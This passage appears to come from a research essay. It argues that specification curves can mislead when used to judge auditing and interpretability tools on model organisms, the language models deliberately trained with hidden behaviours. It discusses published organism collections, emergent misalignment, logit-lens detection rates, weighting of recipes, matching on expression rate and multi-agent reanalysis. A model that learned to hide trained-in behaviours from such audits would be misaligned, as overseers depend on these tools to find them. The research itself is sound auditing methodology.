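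Researchers can avoid training new organisms by reusing published ones. Szablewski and colleagues have released all their organisms and students, along with the data and code. The largest collection, *Spillover Model Organisms* by cds-jb, has 2,783 organisms on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, each with one deliberate behaviour in a narrow domain. All of them are rank-16 LoRA adapters on Qwen3-14B, trained on synthetic documents. Researchers could use them to test whether a tool's success carries over from one behaviour to another, but not whether it depends on the base model or the training objective.

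Published organisms also rarely have matched expression rates. Researchers could lower the rates of stronger LoRA organisms by shrinking the adapter, as Wang and colleagues did to repair damage. Each weakened copy should replace its original in the curve, because counting both would add a specification without adding an independent model.

### What to report

A reader should be able to check a curve, or redraw it without the specifications they reject. At a minimum, that requires:

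- the claim, the number that stands for it, and the scale of that number
- all training choices and all analysis choices, in separate lists, with a reason for every option left out and a note of whether the decision came before the results
- the number of trained models next to the number of specifications, including runs that failed
- each organism's expression rate with and without the trigger, the number of test prompts, and the judge's accuracy on labelled examples
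- the scores of control organisms, or another noise floor and the rule behind it
- the median, the range and the share above the noise floor, with an interval from resampling whole models
- the share of variance for each choice, next to the share expected by chance
- a file with every estimate, its choices and its seed

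## When would a specification curve mislead?

A specification curve can mislead researchers even when they calculate every estimate on it correctly. The curve may mix answers to different questions, and its shape depends on which specifications they listed. The training recipes it covers may also differ from those used for the models they care about. Matching organisms by expression rate removes one source of bias but can introduce another.

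### Curves that mix different questions

Suppose researchers want to know how much a union job raises wages, and they can't decide whether to control for occupation. If people's occupations affect both their chance of getting a union job and their pay, the researchers have to control for occupation. But if getting a union job changes people's occupations, controlling for it removes part of the effect they want to measure. The researchers can't tell from the data which account is right, so a typical specification curve includes both kinds of estimate, along with others that aren't justified under either account.

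Okubo (2026), in *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls*, proposes drawing each plausible account as a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. Each graph determines which sets of control variables give a valid estimate, so researchers can group the specifications by graph and judge robustness within each group. Okubo did this for three findings that looked fragile when all specifications were pooled.

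| Question | All specifications pooled | Sorted by causal graph |
|---|---|---|
| Do feminine names make hurricanes deadlier? | 12.5% of 16 estimates significant | 0% to 25% significant, depending on the graph |
| Does job training raise earnings? | 256 estimates from about −$8,500 to +$1,700, half of them positive | Average of about +$1,000 under both graphs that Okubo defends |
| Do union jobs raise wages? | 22% of 768 estimates negative | Every valid estimate positive and significant under six graphs |

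The hurricane finding stayed fragile whichever graph Okubo used. The job-training estimates varied so much because many specifications left out people's earnings before the programme. An experiment with the same trainees found a gain of $1,794, and every estimate from the two defended graphs falls within the experiment's 95% interval.

Only the conclusion about unions was completely reversed. The negative estimates came from specifications that no graph allowed, such as those that controlled for the type of job but not for schooling. The remaining estimates differed only in size, with a wage gain of about 11% if occupation comes first and 7% if the union job does. The reversal depends on which graphs Okubo listed. Under a seventh graph, in which occupation affects union status and union status later affects occupation, no set of controls in the data gives a valid estimate.

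Pooling can hide a disagreement as easily as exaggerate one. In a simulation with a true effect of 0.5, all the pooled estimates were positive and 98.7% were significant, so the finding looked robust. But the average estimates under four rival graphs were 0.50, 0.39, 0.20 and 0.09.

To separate the two kinds of variation, Okubo splits the variance of the estimates. If group $g$ has weight $w_g$, mean $\mu_g$ and variance $v_g$, and $\bar\mu$ is the weighted mean of all the groups, then

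$$\operatorname{Var}=\underbrace{\sum_g w_g v_g}_{\text{within groups}}+\underbrace{\sum_g w_g(\mu_g-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{between groups}}$$

Researchers studying model organisms could do the same with one group for each kind of training data. They should also check the size of the differences between groups, because the between-group share can be high by chance. When Okubo simulated groups with identical true means, the median share was still 49%, although the differences were tiny.

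Emergent misalignment shows why the grouping matters. Organisms trained on different kinds of bad advice had similar misalignment directions, but insecure code gave a very different one, so an average cosine would describe neither case. The code organisms are a fair test of the claim that emergent misalignment has one mechanism whatever the training data, and that claim fails. If the claim is only about organisms trained on advice, the code result shows where the mechanism stops and shouldn't be counted as a failed replication.

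A researcher could use this reasoning to excuse any failure by saying afterwards that the dataset was outside the claim's scope. Stating the scope before seeing the results prevents this. The scope can't be limited to particular seeds, however, so a result that changes with the seed counts against the finding.

### Why the share that agrees is not a probability

If 80% of specifications show a tool working, that figure describes the list of specifications someone wrote, not the probability that the tool works. Saraceno and Calcagnì don't interpret such frequencies as probabilities, because they don't assume that researchers drew the specifications at random from a larger population of analyses.

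The 15 logit-lens scores for the OLMo submarine organisms show how much the list matters. Suppose we count the lens as working when it puts at least 1% of its probability on relevant words.

| Specifications listed | Share in which the lens works |
|---|---|
| Layers 7, 14 and 15 | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Layers 14 and 15 only | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| All three layers, plus two earlier ones with scores near zero (hypothetical) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
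| All three layers, plus the Jacobian lens in layer 15 | 13 of 20 (65%) |

The organisms are the same in every row. Adding early layers, where the lens is known to be poor, makes its success look fragile, while adding the Jacobian lens in the last layer makes it look more robust, although there it only repeats the logit lens's results. Someone who wanted to argue that the lens doesn't work could also add the early layers, because that conclusion would then hold in 17 of 25 specifications instead of 7 of 15.

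Real disputes have also depended on which specifications were included. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams that ran specification curves on the same three datasets about teenagers' well-being and technology use. One team concluded that any association was small. The other made different choices, looked specifically at girls and social media, and found a substantial negative association.

Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, trace many of these arguments to a disagreement about what a multiverse is for. On an "estimate-centric" view, the spread of estimates means something by itself, so researchers can count how many are positive or significant. A "specification-centric" view holds that an estimate means little without the choices that produced it. As an example of the first approach, they cite a study in which researchers ran 3.6 billion specifications on political science questions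 and concluded from the counts that many findings were unreliable. Katrin Auspurg objected that many of the specifications were unjustified. According to Okubo, only 1,152 of 92,160 passed her rules in one application. The original researchers answered that what counts as justified is contested.

The specification-centric view is more useful for model organisms. A developer choosing an auditing tool learns little from a 53% success rate across specifications, but can act on knowing that the tool fails in the middle of the network. A longer list of specifications isn't automatically better. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde and colleagues recommend a bounded set of justified alternatives, with a clear account of what researchers left out.

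Rohrer and colleagues discuss treating every result on a curve as possible, however rarely it occurs, instead of reading frequencies as probabilities. This gives duplicate specifications no extra weight, but it gives a single bad specification as much influence as a hundred good ones. The approach makes sense only if every specification is defensible, and it rarely gives researchers the clear answer they want.

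*IPMAN* presents a tree plot for the specification-centric view. An algorithm finds the choice that best divides the estimates into a high group and a low group, then repeats this within each group. It then removes the branches that explain little. In a reduced hurricane multiverse of 144 specifications, only one combination of four choices consistently gave negative estimates. If the 15 logit-lens scores were put on a logarithmic scale, the first split would separate layer 7 from the other two layers.

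The tree is also informative when it fits poorly. In a multiverse of text-analysis methods that ran every specification with three seeds, the full tree explained only 58% of the variance for one of the studies. The other 42% came from the seeds, so the researchers' choices could not explain it.

A genuine probability requires a population of analyses to sample from. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) uses AI agents to provide one. Its "m-value" is the probability that an analysis would produce a claim at least as extreme as the published one, estimated by having agents run many plausible analyses. The m-value shows whether a published result is unusual among the analyses such agents would run, but not how likely the result is to be true. It will also reflect any blind spot the agents share.

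### Which recipes should count most?

A specification curve can mislead when it gives every recipe equal weight, because recipes are rarely equally relevant. Someone stress-testing an auditing tool wants to know how badly it can perform, while someone predicting its performance on deployed models cares mainly about recipes that resemble ordinary training.

Researchers can give the relevant recipes more weight, report them separately, or report the worst result. The table shows the result of each approach for the OLMo organisms' logit-lens scores, using the best layer for each organism. Integrated DPO, which hides the behaviour in a small part of a large ordinary dataset, counts as the most realistic recipe here.

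| Summary | Submarines | Cake facts |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 23.7% | 0.69% |
| Half the weight on integrated DPO, the rest shared equally | 16.1% | 0.49% |
| Integrated DPO only | 3.4% | 0.20% |
| Worst recipe | 3.4% | 0.01% |

For submarines, the equal-weight average is seven times the score on the realistic recipe. Most of that average comes from the one organism trained on unmixed transcripts.

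Nobody knows the right weights. Statisticians have proposed weighting each model by how well it fits the data, but Okubo notes that in one example a single model received 94% of the weight. We can't measure fit for model organisms, because we have no collection of deployed models with known hidden behaviours to compare them with. Any weights are therefore a judgement about how such behaviours arise.

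Researchers can at least show how much that judgement matters. Okubo reports the range of a summary over all weightings that give each graph at least 5% of the weight. Applying the same rule to the five submarine recipes gives averages from 8.5% to 57.5%. With a range that wide, a single weighted average would mostly reflect the choice of weights.

A separate curve for the realistic recipes is easier to interpret, because readers can see exactly which recipes it includes and object to a particular one. However, it has a smaller sample. In the main OLMo comparison, the realistic subset contains one organism per behaviour, so it can't show how much the score would vary between training runs.

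Economists have also reported worst cases since the 1980s, using "extreme bounds analysis", which gives only the smallest and largest estimates. This suits stress tests, but the worst result tends to get worse as recipes are added, even if every recipe is equally good. With 36 independent organisms whose scores vary only through normally distributed noise, the lowest score will on average be about 2.1 standard deviations below the mean. Researchers should therefore retrain the worst recipe with new seeds before concluding that the tool fails on it. For cakes, several scores are too close to zero to tell which recipe is worst.

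For most purposes, reporting separate curves, along with the worst case after retraining, seems better than weighting the recipes, because few people need an average over all of them.

### How matching can distort a comparison

When researchers match models on expression rate, they hold constant a result of training, which can change what a comparison between recipes measures.

In an invented example, the training format has no effect on how readable an organism is. Every 100 training examples add two points to a tool's score, whether they are transcripts or documents, but transcripts teach the behaviour faster.

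| | Transcripts | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Expression rate gained per 100 examples | 3 points | 1 point |
| Tool score gained per 100 examples | 2 points | 2 points |
| **After 1,000 examples each** | | |
| Expression rate | 30% | 10% |
| Tool score | 20 | 20 |
| **Matched at a 30% expression rate** | | |
| Examples needed | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Tool score | 20 | 60 |

After matching, the document organism looks three times as readable. A researcher might conclude that documents leave a clearer trace, even though the whole difference comes from the extra training. This could happen in practice, since the organisms that Szablewski and colleagues matched had very different amounts of training.

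Matching can also distort a comparison through selection. Suppose half the training runs change the model deeply, giving a tool score of 60, and the other half change it only superficially, giving a score of 20. A strong recipe reaches the target rate in every run, so its organisms average 40. A weak recipe reaches the target only when the change is deep, so the organisms that researchers keep average 60. The weak recipe seems to produce more readable organisms, although it has no effect on how deep the change is. The risk is greatest when researchers train many candidates and discard most of them, as with the biased medical models, where 163 of 603 passed.

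If an auditor meets a model that shows a behaviour 30% of the time, the matched comparison still correctly shows that the document-trained model would be easier to catch. It is misleading only as an explanation of why that model is easier to catch.

Researchers can save checkpoints throughout each run and plot the tool's score twice, once against the expression rate and once against the number of training examples, so that they don't have to choose which of the two to hold equal across recipes. In the invented example, the two recipes would follow different lines on the first plot and the same line on the second, showing that training length was responsible for the difference. Checkpoints from one run aren't independent organisms, but they take almost no extra compute to produce.

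To detect selection, researchers can separately report the organisms that missed the target. Okubo similarly separated the union-wage specifications that dropped workers with extreme wages, which selects people by the outcome under study. Dropping the one affected worker moved the estimates by less than 0.004. If including the unmatched organisms changes a tool's results just as little, selection is probably not a serious problem.

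### Preregistration, independent teams and AI agents

Preregistration limits researchers' freedom to choose a convenient list of analyses. Rohrer and colleagues warn that researchers may publish a multiverse only when it supports their conclusion, or decide which analyses are "equivalent" after seeing which ones agree. Short and colleagues include preregistration in their guide to planning a multiverse, and Okubo suggests registering the causal graphs as well. For a model organism, researchers would register the claim's scope, the recipes, the target expression rate and the rule for discarding damaged models. Preregistration can't guarantee a good list, since researchers can still register a poor choice of layers.

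Independent teams can find choices that the original researchers never considered. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) describes 504 reanalyses of 100 published studies by 457 analysts. Of the reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Effect sizes agreed less often, with only 34% of the new estimates within 0.05 standard deviations of the original.

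Most of the studies had only five reanalyses, far too few to cover the possible combinations. The analysts also worked with existing data. A team that retests a finding about a model organism can also train its own organism, which lets it vary the training recipe as well as the analysis.

AI agents make it affordable to run many analyses. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude agents the same stock-market data and six questions. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, while the human study it imitated had used 343 researchers and roughly 27 person-years of work. The agents disagreed much as people do. Those that measured trading volume in dollars found it growing by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found it shrinking by 4.6%.

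Written reviews from other agents left the spread of answers almost unchanged. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports narrowed the spread sharply, but mostly because they copied the reports. On the volume question, 87% of the agents using dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those using shares switched to dollars. Agreement among agents that have seen each other's work is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

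Gao and Xiao then built a system in which one agent lists the possible choices, another rejects invalid ones and chooses the significance test before any results exist, a third runs the analyses, and a fourth checks the code. They applied it to ten published papers and obtained 1,755 estimates for a total of $553, with a median of $56 and about three hours of agent time per paper. The share of specifications that supported a paper's conclusion ranged from 0% to 78%. In eight of the papers, a single choice could move that share by at least 15 percentage points.

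The share of specifications that support a conclusion can mislead without context. One paper's conclusion held in 47% of specifications, but 90 of the 91 supporting specifications also detected an "effect" before the treatment had happened.

The system's verdicts depend on the model that runs it. Gao and Xiao repeated the process with another company's model, which reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. For one of the others, the second model never proposed a control for existing trends, and the share supporting the conclusion rose from 10% to 46%. In the earlier experiment, none of the 150 agents proposed a way of measuring change that 58% of the human teams used. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, giving agents different personas was enough to produce opposing conclusions from the same data. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports that agents with different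 models and personas reach different but defensible conclusions.

Even when many analyses are inexpensive to run, people still have to decide which choices are defensible enough to include. In *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, a blog post about her paper with Rohrer and Gelman, Jessica Hullman (2026) sees no reason to expect researchers to agree on a multiverse more easily than on a single analysis. Agents from several companies could help by proposing options that any one model would miss.

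Agents could already take over much of the analysis of model organisms, such as trying other layers, judges and reference models on published weights. But reanalysing a single published organism can't show whether another recipe or seed would have changed the result, because that requires training more organisms.
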